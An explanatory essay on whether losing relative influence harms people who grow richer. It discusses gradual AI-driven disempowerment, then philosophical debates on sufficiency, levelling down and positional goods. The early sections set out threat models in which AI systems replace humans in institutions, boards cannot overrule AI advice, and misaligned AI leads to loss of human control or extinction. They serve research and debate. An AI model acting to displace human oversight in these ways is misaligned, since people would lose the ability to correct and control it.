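# Does losing relative influence harm people who are growing richer and safer?

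## How people can grow richer while their influence shrinks

Relative disempowerment happens when people lose influence over the decisions that shape the world around them while their wealth, health and safety hold steady or improve. Landed nobles, prosperous minorities and small states have all experienced some version of it, with very different outcomes.

The question has drawn new attention since 2025 because some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make most of humanity richer but less influential. Ezra Klein of The New York Times described this bargain in October 2026. Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, a summary on a Bulgarian news site, describes people getting cheap energy, new medicines and an economy in which machines do almost everything, and in return losing their leading role in manufacturing, science and governance. Whether people who accept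 such a bargain lose anything that matters depends partly on facts about the world and partly on what "worse off" means.

### Absolute gain and relative decline

An absolute gain is a rise in the amount a person has, and a relative decline is a fall in their share of the total. Both can happen at once. Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year in a world that produces $100 trillion a year, roughly today's figure. World output then grows 10,000-fold to $1 million trillion, while this person's income grows 100-fold to $5 million and prices stay the same. They can buy 100 times as much as before, but their share of world output has fallen to a hundredth of what it was.

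| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | $5 million | 100 times larger |
| World output | $100 trillion | $1 million trillion | 10,000 times larger |
| Income as a share of output | 1 part in 2 billion | 1 part in 200 billion | 100 times smaller |
| Output per head, with 8 billion people | $12,500 | $125 million | 10,000 times larger |

Suppose a person's income rises from $50,000 to $5 million while the economy grows 10,000-fold and the population stays the same. The person is 100 times richer, but their share of total output has fallen to one hundredth of what it was. Their income has gone from four times average output per head to one twenty-fifth of it. They would have needed an income of $500 million to keep their original share.

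A share falls whenever the whole grows faster than the part. For example, if a household's income grows by 4 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 7 per cent, after 24 years its income has multiplied by about 2.6 while its share of total income has roughly halved. The reverse also happens. A merchant who loses a tenth of his fortune in a crash that ruins all his rivals is poorer but holds a larger share of the merchants' combined wealth.

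The arithmetic doesn't determine who receives the rest of the new output. It might go to other people, companies, governments or AI systems, and forecasts differ about who will own the capital that produces it.

### Influence

Influence here means the ability to affect collective decisions and how resources are used, whether by vote, money, labour, force or persuasion. Wealth buys a good deal of influence, but it is only one source, and for most people in history it has not been the main one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which gave the current debate its name, lists others: people vote, choose what to buy, strike, boycott, refuse orders and, as a last resort, revolt.

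Most items on that list depend on withholding something that somebody else needs. A strike hurts an employer who cannot run the factory without the strikers, and a soldier's refusal matters to a ruler who has no other soldiers. A bank balance gives its owner nothing to withhold except spending, so a person's share of income can change independently of their share of influence. Someone who gives up a job for a generous state payment may gain income while losing the power to strike. A rich foreign resident may own half a street but have no vote in the town.

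Influence is hard to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a number between 0 and 1 for the effective agency of humanity as a whole. The paper describes the number as shorthand with no calibrated scale, and notes that it leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still contest. It also treats the choice of which forms of influence matter as a value judgment that measurement can't settle. Any claim that a group has lost half its influence therefore depends on a judgment about how much each form of influence counts, such as voting compared with earning a wage.

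### Harm, wrong and dislike

A change harms a person if it leaves them worse off than some baseline. To wrong a person is to give them a justified complaint, usually by breaking a promise or violating a right. Harm and wrong often go together, but either can occur alone. A baker who opens a better shop across the road from another baker harms him by reducing his takings, but she doesn't wrong him if she competes fairly. A landlord who enters a tenant's flat without permission and leaves everything as he found it wrongs her, even though he may do her no harm that she will ever notice.

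Merely disliking a change is different again. A man who hates the new colour of his neighbour's front door is, on most views, no worse off in any way that counts, and he has no complaint to make. (The line is harder to hold for philosophers who equate a person's welfare with the satisfaction of their preferences, since on that view even the door costs him a little.)

A shareholder can grow richer while losing influence. Suppose a woman owns 10 per cent of a company worth $1 million, a stake of $100,000. The directors issue new shares to an outside investor, the company's value rises to $10 million, and her holding shrinks to 2 per cent. Her stake has doubled to $200,000, but her vote counts for a fifth of what it did. If the company's rules entitled her to vote on the new issue and the directors went ahead without asking, they wronged her, even though she gained $100,000. If the rules gave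 her no such right, she may simply wish that things had gone otherwise. Whether the directors harmed her is less clear, because that depends on what her vote was worth to her.

Whether the earner in the example above has been harmed depends just as much on the baseline. The earner makes $4.95 million a year more than last year, but $495 million a year less than if everyone's share had stayed constant. A third baseline is the income the earner would have had without the technology, which perhaps would have stayed at $50,000 or risen slightly. People who agree on every figure can therefore disagree about harm. They can also disagree about whether losing influence is a harm in itself. If having a say is part of a good life in its own right, a person could be 100 times richer and still worse off on balance. If it is useful only for getting other things, losing it does harm only if those things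 fail to arrive or last.

### Why some researchers expect the decline

The expectation rests on an explanation of why institutions have treated ordinary people as well as they have. Economies and governments cause plenty of misery, including through wars and pollution, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes this as evidence that large institutions serve human interests on net. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions do so. People exert explicit control over them, chiefly through elections and what they choose to buy. Institutions have also needed human participation to function, which pushed them toward human interests even where nobody was deliberately directing them.

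Firms needed workers, and the wages they paid made those workers customers whose purchases decided what firms produced. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so a government that ruined its population lost its revenue and its army. Culture depended on people to pass it on, and a belief or custom that killed its followers or left them unable to feed themselves tended to disappear with them. Tom Davidson, who is otherwise critical of the thesis, praises this last point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He writes that cultural change has so far stayed within the range that keeps people economically productive and therefore alive, and that this limit disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete.

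On this account, AI weakens the dependence by offering a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, from factory work and management to art and companionship. Competition spreads the change, because companies that automate take business from those that don't, and politicians with AI advisers beat rivals without them. 80,000 Hours describes how people might experience this. Early adopters succeed, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI system's advice, and the share price plummets because the system had the better strategy. Officials discover that they don't understand the software that runs public services well enough to change it.

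This sequence does not require an AI system that seeks power or deceives anyone. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people could lose control of the future even if every system faithfully followed its operator's goals.

Once people are no longer necessary, the reasons for looking after them weaken. *Position*, the paper's International Conference on Machine Learning version, gives the example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits, which would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented because their work would no longer fund it. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more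 workers. This is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could simply use the state to protect their place in the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people become richer but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose the means to meet their needs. Their gravest prediction, that humans could go extinct, concerns absolute disempowerment. People need a great deal of land, energy and material to live, and institutions that have no use for people might devote those resources to something else. They also consider that people who had lost only influence could become poor if their property were seized. How often relative disempowerment becomes absolute is one of the main points in dispute.

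The thesis is contested, and it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on observation of the process. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not do what the people in charge of them want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. If he is right, gradual disempowerment is largely a new description of two familiar dangers. He also finds the paper's economic argument unconvincing as stated, although he grants that a state loses a reason to serve citizens whose labour has no economic value. Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and that in one of them AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them. It is fair to question that lack of challenge, since people have challenged most large transfers of power that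 they noticed. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are. Despite these doubts, by October 2026 CBS News was presenting the idea to general readers in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem."

Prosperity would not prove that people had kept their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and of any realistic way of getting it back, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity." People often delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and central banks, but keep the ability to change the arrangement. Under this definition, delegation is disempowerment only when people permanently lose that ability. The definition leaves open how bad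 it would be for humanity to be rich but powerless. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and fundamentally control.

### The disputed claim

Some people claim that if advanced AI makes people richer and safer in absolute terms, their shrinking share of influence neither harms nor wrongs them. Matthew Barnett defended a similar claim in a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that as economies grow, groups commonly lose relative power without their members becoming worse off. Some who accept the first claim also hold the sufficiency view, on which inequality stops mattering morally once everyone has enough.

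One reply is that the value of influence depends entirely on how much other people have, so a person whose share shrinks has lost influence. Another is that security depends on relative power, because a much stronger party will keep a promise of safety only as long as it has reason to. A third is that large gaps in power invite later expropriation, in which a state or stronger group takes property without fair compensation. Much of the material for this last reply comes from historians of persecuted minorities.

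## The argument that losing influence does no harm to people who have enough

Someone who thinks that people can lose influence without suffering any harm or wrong can set out the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone ends up with enough.
2. Everyone ends up better off than before.
3. Once everyone has enough, or once everyone has gained, it doesn't matter how large anyone's share is.
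4. Influence is valuable only for what it secures, such as income, health and safety.
5. Therefore losing influence neither harms nor wrongs anyone.

Whether everyone will have enough and whether everyone will gain are mostly questions of fact, and people can try to forecast the answers. But the first also requires a moral decision about how much is enough, and the second requires one about which starting point to measure gains from. The claims about shares and about the value of influence are moral, so no forecast could confirm or refute them.

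The argument also relies on an unstated factual assumption that the gains will last without the influence that protected them. Suppose a tenant gives up a ten-year lease for a larger flat that the landlord can reclaim at a week's notice. She has more space, but it isn't clear that she is better off.

People who have enough can still be harmed or wronged. A thief who takes $10,000 from a billionaire harms and wrongs him, even though the billionaire still has far more than he needs. To show that losing influence does no harm, the defender has to rely on the claim that everyone is better off, counting everything that matters to them. The claim about shares addresses a different complaint, that the new division is unfair.

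Neither claim covers broken promises. The shareholder whose directors ignored her right to vote had a complaint even though her stake doubled in value. Some philosophers would deny this, as Larry Temkin points out in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. They hold that rights exist to protect people's interests, so breaching a right is not bad in itself when it benefits some people and harms nobody. On that view, showing that no one was harmed is enough to show that no one was wronged. Anyone who rejects that view also needs to know how people lost their influence, for example whether they lost it in fair competition or because a government ignored its constitution.

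### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote the best-known defence of the claim that shares stop mattering once people have enough. He published it as an article in 1987 and restated it in *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal* (2015). His "doctrine of sufficiency" holds that the morally important thing about money is that everyone should have enough. If everyone did, it would be "of no special or deliberate concern" that some people had more than others. Philosophers call views of this kind sufficientarian.

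Frankfurt suspects that people who object to inequality are really objecting to poverty. A slum beside a mansion disturbs most people, but the gap between a surgeon and a billionaire doesn't, though it may be just as large in dollars. He also thinks comparing incomes does damage, because a person who decides how much money to want by looking at what others have stops working out what his own life requires.

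Equal shares can even be a disaster. Frankfurt imagines ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive when only forty units exist. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but if eight people get five units each, those eight survive.

This example supports Frankfurt's doctrine less than it appears to, because it treats having enough as having enough to survive. Frankfurt means that a person is content, or could reasonably be content, with the money he has, and he says that someone who can barely get by does not have enough. *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* (Chung 2016) reworks the example to fit that definition. Everyone still needs five units of medicine to survive, but they need between six and twelve, depending on the person, to be reasonably content. If the aim is for as many people as possible to have enough, the medicine goes to the six who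 are easiest to satisfy, in portions of 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the other four die. Chung concludes that the doctrine needs to give some priority to the worst-off, which brings it closer to the egalitarian views that Frankfurt meant to defeat.

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) argues for a threshold in a different way. He argues that an impartial and compassionate observer would give extra weight to people whose lives are going badly, but that this extra concern stops above some level of welfare. In his main example, someone can give fine wine either to ten rich people, whose welfare is 80 on an imaginary scale, or to 10,000 super-rich people at 90. The wine would raise each recipient's welfare by two points. Crisp sees no reason to favour the rich merely because the super-rich are better off, and he thinks this would be true even if the two groups were the same size.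 In his reply, *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), Temkin acknowledges that the case threatens egalitarianism as well as its intended target, the view that benefits always matter more the worse off their recipients are.

Crisp's version of sufficientarianism is too weak to support the argument about influence, because it is consistent with the view that losing influence harms people who have enough. He says that compassion stops applying above the threshold but ordinary benevolence continues, and he allows that above it one might simply add up everyone's gains and losses. A person who falls from 90 to 85 therefore still loses something, though she has no claim to be helped before other people.

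### Where the threshold lies

Critics of sufficientarianism ask why the line for having enough should fall in one place and not slightly higher or lower. Frankfurt says someone has enough if he has no active interest in getting more and could reasonably feel that way. Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, objects that basing the line on a person's attitude can put it too high or too low. An entrepreneur with an enormous fortune may still crave more money and so not have "enough". A farm worker in debt to his landowner may feel satisfied only because he doesn't know that wages are higher elsewhere.

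Frankfurt grants that discouragement may lead people to settle for too little, and that a person's failure to complain doesn't prove that his life is fulfilling. But he adds that adjusting one's desires to one's circumstances doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. A slow loss of influence raises the same difficulty, because people who have never had a say in how their city runs may not miss it.

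Crisp measures welfare instead of satisfaction. He thinks that roughly "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet" is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough. The philosopher Paula Casal, who wrote an influential critique of sufficientarianism in 2007, replied that if eighty years is more than enough, seventy-something should be enough. She argued that Crisp's principle would then allow us to let all of humanity die at seventy-something to provide any nontrivial benefit to one person just below the threshold.

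Whom to help can depend on where the threshold is set. In Crisp's example, one person's welfare stands at 22 and everyone in a larger group stands at 26. Crisp accepts that if the threshold is 25, it is better to raise the one person to 24 than to raise the whole group to 100. If the threshold were 21, everyone would already have enough, and anyone who simply added up the gains would help the group.

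Sufficientarians have tried to give the threshold a firmer basis. Huseby (2020), in *Sufficiency and the Threshold Question*, discusses the objection that distribution can hardly be very important just below a threshold and not required at all just above it. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, propose that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central parts of human life. This definition gives a reason for drawing the line where they do, but it also means that someone can be rich and still not have enough. A rich man whose business licence, home and children's schooling all depend on one official's goodwill seems to be under this kind of pressure.

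The vagueness of the line wouldn't matter much if everyone ended up far above it. Few people would deny that someone who earns $5 million a year, at today's prices, has enough money. People might still disagree about whether that person has enough security, or enough control over their own life.

### Dividing what is left over

Casal separated two claims that sufficientarians usually make together. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarises them. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements, such as equality, are irrelevant. As Rondel notes, almost all egalitarians accept the positive thesis, so only the negative thesis threatens their view. The argument about influence also needs the negative thesis, because people can agree that everyone should have enough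 and still disagree about whether anyone may complain when their share of the rest falls.

*Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes Casal's objection that Frankfurt never shows that the division of additional resources stops mattering once everyone has enough. Suppose a town of 1,000 comfortable households sells the mineral rights under its common land for $1 billion. The council could give every household $1 million, or it could give $100 million each to the ten households that come first alphabetically. Everyone has enough in either case, so under the negative thesis the other 990 households have no grounds to complain about the second division.

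Most people would think they do have one. Frankfurt could not reply that the money is worthless to people who have enough, because he accepts that they might enjoy having more and even give up some leisure to get it. He could say that the land belongs to the whole town, so the council is taking the households' property, and the gap between them doesn't matter. This reply works only where people already have a claim to what is being divided. Citizens of a democracy have such a claim to political influence because the law gives each of them a vote, but nobody has a similar claim to a fixed share of the economy.

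Some sufficientarians make weaker claims. Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, holds that most comparisons between people have no moral significance, which leaves room for exceptions. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, argues that we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and that once they do, our reasons for giving them further benefits change. For example, need might stop counting while fairness or merit still counted. *Why not More Equality?* interprets Shields as agnostic about inequality above the threshold, whereas Frankfurt is indifferent to it. The paper suggests that an agnostic might still have a practical reason to deal with poverty first and leave other inequalities aside.

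These weaker views are easier to defend, but they don't show that losing influence wrongs no one. If our reasons change once people have enough, a person with plenty of money could still have a fair complaint about losing influence. Someone defending the argument would have to show that none of the remaining reasons supports that complaint. Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them.

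### When everyone gains

The rising-tide argument holds that a change which benefits everyone gives no one a complaint, whether or not they have enough. It draws on the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto's idea that an outcome is optimal if nobody's situation can improve without someone else's getting worse. Temkin reports that many economists think it irrational and wrong to prevent gains that come at no one's expense. The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein applied this reasoning to incomes in *Reducing Poverty, Not Inequality* (1999), arguing that poverty is the real problem and that there is nothing wrong with the well-off becoming richer if nobody else has less.

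The levelling-down objection, named by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, is the argument that philosophers most often use against valuing equality for its own sake. Crisp illustrates it with two groups of 1,000 people. In the first outcome, everyone's welfare is 9. In the second, everyone in one group is at 99 and everyone in the other is at 100. Someone who thinks that equality is good in itself has to grant that the first outcome is better in at least one respect. Moving everyone from the second outcome to the first would remove 181,000 points of welfare to close a one-point gap, and it would benefit no one. Temkin gives a harsher example, in which half the people in a world are blind and the way to make everyone equal is to blind the other half.

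Temkin accepts that equality is better in one respect even in these cases. He believes that undeserved inequality is unfair, and that unfairness is bad even when other considerations outweigh it. He thinks the objection gets most of its force from what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one.

The Slogan has trouble with future people. Using up the world's resources would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born. Their lives may be worse than the lives other people would have had, but they could not have had better ones, because without our choice they would not have existed. Using up the resources still seems worse, though there may be nobody for whom it is worse. Crisp agrees that the Slogan fails here and replaces it with a narrower principle, that where the same people will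 exist whatever we do, a feature of an outcome cannot count in its favour if it makes someone worse off and benefits nobody. In an interview for the University of Oxford, he explained that ethics concerns how well people's lives go, and not "some abstract relation between people."

The narrower principle is hard to reject, and with it the levelling-down objection still works in ordinary cases, but applying the objection to influence is harder. The numbers in Crisp's example measure how well people's lives go, all things considered, not their income. Someone who moves from 9 to 99 is better off by definition, so if losing influence makes a life worse, the 99 already includes that loss. The example therefore can't show that the loss is harmless. To use it, we would first have to decide whether a person with 100 times the income and much less influence is at 99, 50 or 5, which is what people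 disagree about. The Pareto argument has the same problem, because it applies only after we have established that nobody's situation got worse.

The objection also does not apply to people who value equality as a means to something else. Someone who worries that a very rich minority will rewrite the law thinks the gap will eventually make ordinary people's lives worse. She does not want to make anyone worse off just to make the distribution more equal.

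### Better off than what?

Whether everyone gains also depends on the baseline. Suppose a new technology makes growth possible, and the gains can go either mainly to its owners or equally to everyone. The numbers are imaginary levels of welfare, and the two groups are the same size.

| Outcome | Ordinary people | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 9 | 9 |
| Growth that mostly benefits the owners | 20 | 100 |
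| Growth that everyone shares | 55 | 55 |

When growth mostly benefits the owners, ordinary people are 11 points better off than in the past but 35 points worse off than if everyone had shared the gains. The levelling-down objection is a reason not to return to the first row, where everybody is worse off, but not a reason to reject the third row, where ordinary people do much better. The Pareto principle doesn't favour either kind of growth, since moving from one to the other always makes somebody worse off.

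The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. This rule, his difference principle, would favour shared growth in this example. But if sharing the gains removed so much of the incentive to develop the technology that everyone ended up at 18, ordinary people would be better off at 20, even with the owners at 100. Whether they have a complaint depends partly on whether a fairer division was really available, which economists could dispute at length.

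Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, would deny that ordinary people have any claim to the other 35 points. In his best-known example, fans each pay twenty-five cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes rich as a result. People who didn't buy tickets still have everything they had before, so Nozick thinks they have no grounds to complain of injustice. Similarly, he thinks the crucial question about acquiring an unowned thing is whether it makes others worse off.

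Comparing people with their own past can be badly misleading, though. Suppose two sisters inherit a house equally, and the elder sells it and gives the younger a tenth of the money. The younger sister is richer than before, but she would be right to compare the tenth with the half she should have received. The past is the right baseline only if people had no claim to more. Examples of groups that lost power while growing richer, such as the British aristocracy in Matthew Barnett's comparison, don't show how those groups would have fared if they had kept their power.

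Influence can also determine which row of the table people end up in. Workers who can strike and voters who can remove a government can demand shared growth. If they lose those powers and the owners then keep most of the gains, ordinary people end up at 20 when they could have been at 55. Measured against that 55, losing influence harmed them, even if influence is valuable only for what it helps people get.

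### From money to power

Frankfurt wrote mainly about money, and his own text limits how far his conclusions extend to power. He warns that the very rich have a serious advantage, which they may exploit to gain improper influence over elections and regulation, and he wants legislation to protect these processes from abuse. That remedy requires lawmakers who answer to people other than the rich, and a population that had already lost its influence could not count on having such lawmakers.

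Frankfurt also makes an exception for competition. Large sums of money can bring power, prestige and other advantages over rivals, so someone likely to compete for these can't work out how much money is enough without considering how much the rivals will have. This exception covers a candidate for office whose opponent can spend ten times as much. If influence generally works this way, his doctrine gives no reason to ignore people's shares of it.

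A defender could answer that contented people don't need to compete. Someone with no interest in status can ignore the neighbours' new car, and perhaps someone with no interest in politics can ignore the neighbours' new influence. But laws and taxes also apply to people who ignore politics. A woman who never votes still has to leave her home if the government lawfully acquires it for a motorway.

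In the second half of *On Inequality*, the book that contains the 2015 text, Frankfurt extends his argument beyond money in one respect, by denying that equal rights, equal respect or equal opportunity has any value in itself. Rondel responds by imagining a society of millionaires and billionaires in which everyone has enough money, but the billionaires hold most of the political power and dominate the millionaires. He thinks equality would still matter there. Rondel expects Frankfurt to answer that this case shows only that economic equality is useful as a means to other things.

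Frankfurt's text supports that expectation. He accepts that undesirable differences in political influence may be a convincing reason to recommend economic equality, as long as nobody treats equality as valuable in itself. This concession undermines the argument that losing influence is harmless, because a millionaire under the billionaires' control can accept Frankfurt's condition and still show that the gap in power leaves her worse off.

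The comparison with money does little to support the remaining premise, that influence is valuable only for what it secures. Frankfurt describes money as a generic instrument of exchange, and a banknote plausibly has no value apart from what it can buy, but having a say in how one's country is run could be different. Frankfurt recognises that a person can have enough money and still be unhappy for lack of goods that money can't replace, such as love or a sense that life is meaningful. He doesn't discuss whether having a say is one of them. People who would refuse to sell their right to vote at any price probably think it is, though people who find politics a chore probably don't.

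## Votes, money and why influence depends on what others have

Even people who value influence only as a tool have reason to care how much of it others hold. Unlike a hammer, which works equally well whatever the neighbours own, a vote has an effect that depends on how many other votes there are. Most other ways of influencing a collective decision work like votes in this respect.

### Positional goods

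The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of positional goods, which economic growth can't make plentiful, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A house in quiet countryside is worth less to its owner as more people move nearby. Hirsch compared competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift developed the idea in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). Brighouse had summarised the argument in a blog post, *More on Positional Goods* (2004), which defines positional goods as those whose absolute value to the people who have them depends on how much they have compared with others. A master's degree is a strong qualification if the other applicants have bachelor's degrees and a weak one if they have doctorates. Health can also be positional, since healthier applicants can work longer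 hours than their competitors. Brighouse and Swift think wealth is partly positional even without competition, because a person much poorer than everyone around her may lose self-respect or be unable to take part in ordinary social life.

The levelling-down objection is persuasive because taking something away from the better-off usually helps nobody, but taking away a positional good can help people who have less. If a country abolished doctorates, people with master's degrees would know no more than before, but they would do better in job interviews. Someone who cares only about how well-off the worst-off are, and not about equality itself, therefore has a reason to want these goods shared more equally.

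Political influence is the standard example of a positional good. Suppose a town has 100 graduates and 100 other adults, each with one vote, and then gives every graduate three votes and everyone else two. The non-graduates have twice as many votes as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. If the two groups disagree, the graduates now always win. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, doubts that most of the other examples are truly positional, but he accepts this one. Printing more ballots doesn't create more political power, and a new public office takes its power from existing offices or from the citizens.

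The total amount of influence is fixed only while the range of things people can decide stays the same. In a note, *Equal Political Liberties* (Freiman 2012) reports Brighouse's example of a Weather Machine that lets a community decide collectively whether it rains. Nobody had any say over the weather before, so the machine increases the total amount of influence. Even a person with one vote in a million gains some influence over the rain.

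### A contest against a richer rival

Money can be a positional good too, when people use it to compete for influence. Suppose a residents' association and a developer each spend $10,000 campaigning over whether the town should sell a park. In the simplest economic model of such a contest, usually credited to Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning is its own spending divided by total spending, so here each has a 50 per cent chance.

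| | Residents spend | Developer spends | Residents' chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| Both budgets grow tenfold | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| Residents' budget grows tenfold, developer's a thousandfold | $100,000 | $10 million | 0.99% |

Multiplying both budgets by the same number leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged, because the number cancels out. If the residents' budget grows tenfold while the developer's grows a thousandfold, the residents' chance of keeping the park falls to 100,000 divided by 10,100,000, or 1 in 101. They can print ten times as many leaflets as before, but they are about 50 times less likely to succeed. They would need $10 million to get back to an even chance.

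The model is crude. Campaign spending usually has diminishing returns, and the faster they set in, the less the residents' chance falls. If a side's strength grows with the square root of its spending, their chance falls only to 1 in 11. It would fall even less if voters decided the question and already had firm views. Freiman mentions that a candidate's height, which spending can't change, can also affect an election.

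The stakes may also grow. If the two sides were competing for money, the residents' expected winnings would be higher than at the start as long as the prize had become more than 50.5 times as valuable, which could happen in a fast-growing economy. Growth doesn't help people who want to keep a particular park or stop a law that would restrict what they can do, since it doesn't make those stakes any larger.

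A sufficientarian therefore can't ignore shares in such a contest. The $10,000 that gave someone a fair chance at the start is nowhere near enough at the end, and neither is $100,000. Frankfurt allowed for this by making an exception for people competing for power.

### Having enough of a say

Some philosophers have applied sufficientarianism to politics. Political equality is the view that everyone should have an equal say, and political sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough of a say. The two are easy to confuse because the worst injustices violate both. A country that bars women from voting gives them less of a say than men and less than enough, so we can't use this case to decide which view is right.

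Defenders of political sufficiency argue that their view can justify one person, one vote, because influence is positional. Suppose two selfish people decide by weighted vote how to divide a cake. If one has 51 per cent of the votes, the other might as well have 1 per cent as 49, because she loses either way. For a good like this, they argue, anything less than an equal share may not be enough.

Following Axelsen and Nielsen, they also think that people need to reach a separate threshold in each central area of life, so more than enough income can't make up for too little say. If this is right, money can't fully compensate people for losing their influence. But the assumption is contested. Someone who believes that a good life can make up for having little say has no reason to accept it, and many people emigrate to richer countries where they can't vote.

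Small inequalities are harder to condemn on grounds of political sufficiency. Suppose the government of a country with five million voters gives one person, chosen at random, a second vote. Surely everyone else still has enough of a say. Defenders of sufficiency reply that political equality faces the same difficulty. If one extra vote among five million is too small to affect whether other people can protect their interests, it doesn't make their opportunities unequal in any way that matters. If it is large enough to matter, it also reduces their say. This reply works well against people who value equal votes for their effects, but less well against someone who thinks the second vote insults everyone else, however little effect it has.

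Political sufficiency, unlike political equality alone, can explain why a democracy is better than a country in which nobody votes. In the second country everyone has an equal say, but a sufficientarian can object that no one has enough. David Estlund makes a similar point about political debate. Strict equality might require giving each side two minutes rather than giving one side 50 and the other 60, although the longer debate would tell voters much more. An egalitarian can avoid this result by adding a minimum that everyone must have, but the minimum is a sufficientarian idea.

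However, having less influence than others doesn't always mean having too little, so the argument from positional goods shows less than it may seem to. Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a society that gives each aristocrat a second vote and argue that this leaves the common people with less status, self-respect and political influence. That seems right if there are many aristocrats. But if there are 1,000 aristocrats and a million commoners, the aristocrats hold only 0.2 per cent of the votes, and the commoners can outvote them. Similarly, poor Americans who can't afford to donate to campaigns have less influence than donors, but probably don't feel the humiliation of people whom the law bars from voting.

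How much of a decline matters therefore depends partly on where the threshold for enough influence lies, which is as hard to place as the threshold for income. On almost any view, the residents whose chance falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent have too little say over the park. If their chance had fallen only to 45 per cent, a sufficientarian might see nothing wrong.

### When growth helps the people with less

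Freiman's main objection in *Priority and Position* is that philosophers have labelled far too many goods positional. As he reads Brighouse and Swift, a good is positional only if increasing its supply can't raise its value to people who have less of it without changing their relative position. He argues that education fails this test. In his example, Donna has a doctorate and beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a research job. Donna then cures cancer, wins new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one she missed. Mary still has less education than Donna, but hers is now worth more because Donna's work created jobs.

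The number of jobs is fixed at any given moment, but Freiman points out that the number of apples is too. A rich man can outbid a poor woman for the last apple in the market, but people don't consider apples positional goods, because farmers can grow more.

Freiman argues that levelling down may also defeat its own purpose. Suppose that limiting education opens five jobs to less-educated people but prevents the creation of six others that they would have taken. The policy was meant to give them more opportunities, but it leaves them with fewer. Freiman cites an estimate that each additional year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to annual economic growth. He calculates that slowing growth from 3 to 2.42 per cent would cost a worker who starts on $20,000 a year nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. He calls his conclusions about actual policies "merely suggestive," since the result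 depends on how much education a government removes and over what period.

Freiman says much the same about wealth and self-respect. People compete in different fields. Philosophers care about publishing in philosophy journals and athletes care about winning championships, so a richer society with more clubs, professions and hobbies gives more people a chance to do well at something. Narrowing the gap in incomes might achieve little, since people often care about rank, and a smaller gap can leave the ranking unchanged. In 1965 the basketball player Bill Russell insisted on being paid $100,001 because his rival Wilt Chamberlain earned $100,000.

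This is a good reply to the view that relative decline is always harmful. A person whose income falls from four times the average to a fraction of it may still gain a better career, more friends and more to be proud of. But Freiman's test gives the opposite result for the park. A larger campaign budget for the developer doesn't create more parks to decide about, and it makes the residents' money less effective. His argument therefore supports treating influence over shared decisions differently from most other things people can have less of.

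Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, explains the difference by separating two kinds of positional good. The value of a position-sensitive good depends on rank only because of circumstances that people can change. Education, for example, helps in the job market partly because employers rank applicants by their qualifications. A government could weaken this connection by forbidding employers to credit qualifications that the job doesn't need, and growth can weaken it by creating more jobs. A position-defined good consists of having a certain rank. A gold medal shows that its winner beat everyone else, which it would no longer do if every runner received one. Neither growth nor a change in the rules can give more people first place.

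Cass argues that a person's status as a citizen depends on how it compares with other people's. If some people rank as higher citizens, others must rank lower, so the best anyone can do for the lowest group is to make everyone equal. Equal status requires that people have certain rights and goods, that everyone knows about them, and that people receive them because they are equals. A group given equal rights out of pity would not have equal status. Cass doesn't require equality everywhere. A manager can give orders at work, and a musician can be far more famous than her neighbours, without either being a higher class of citizen.

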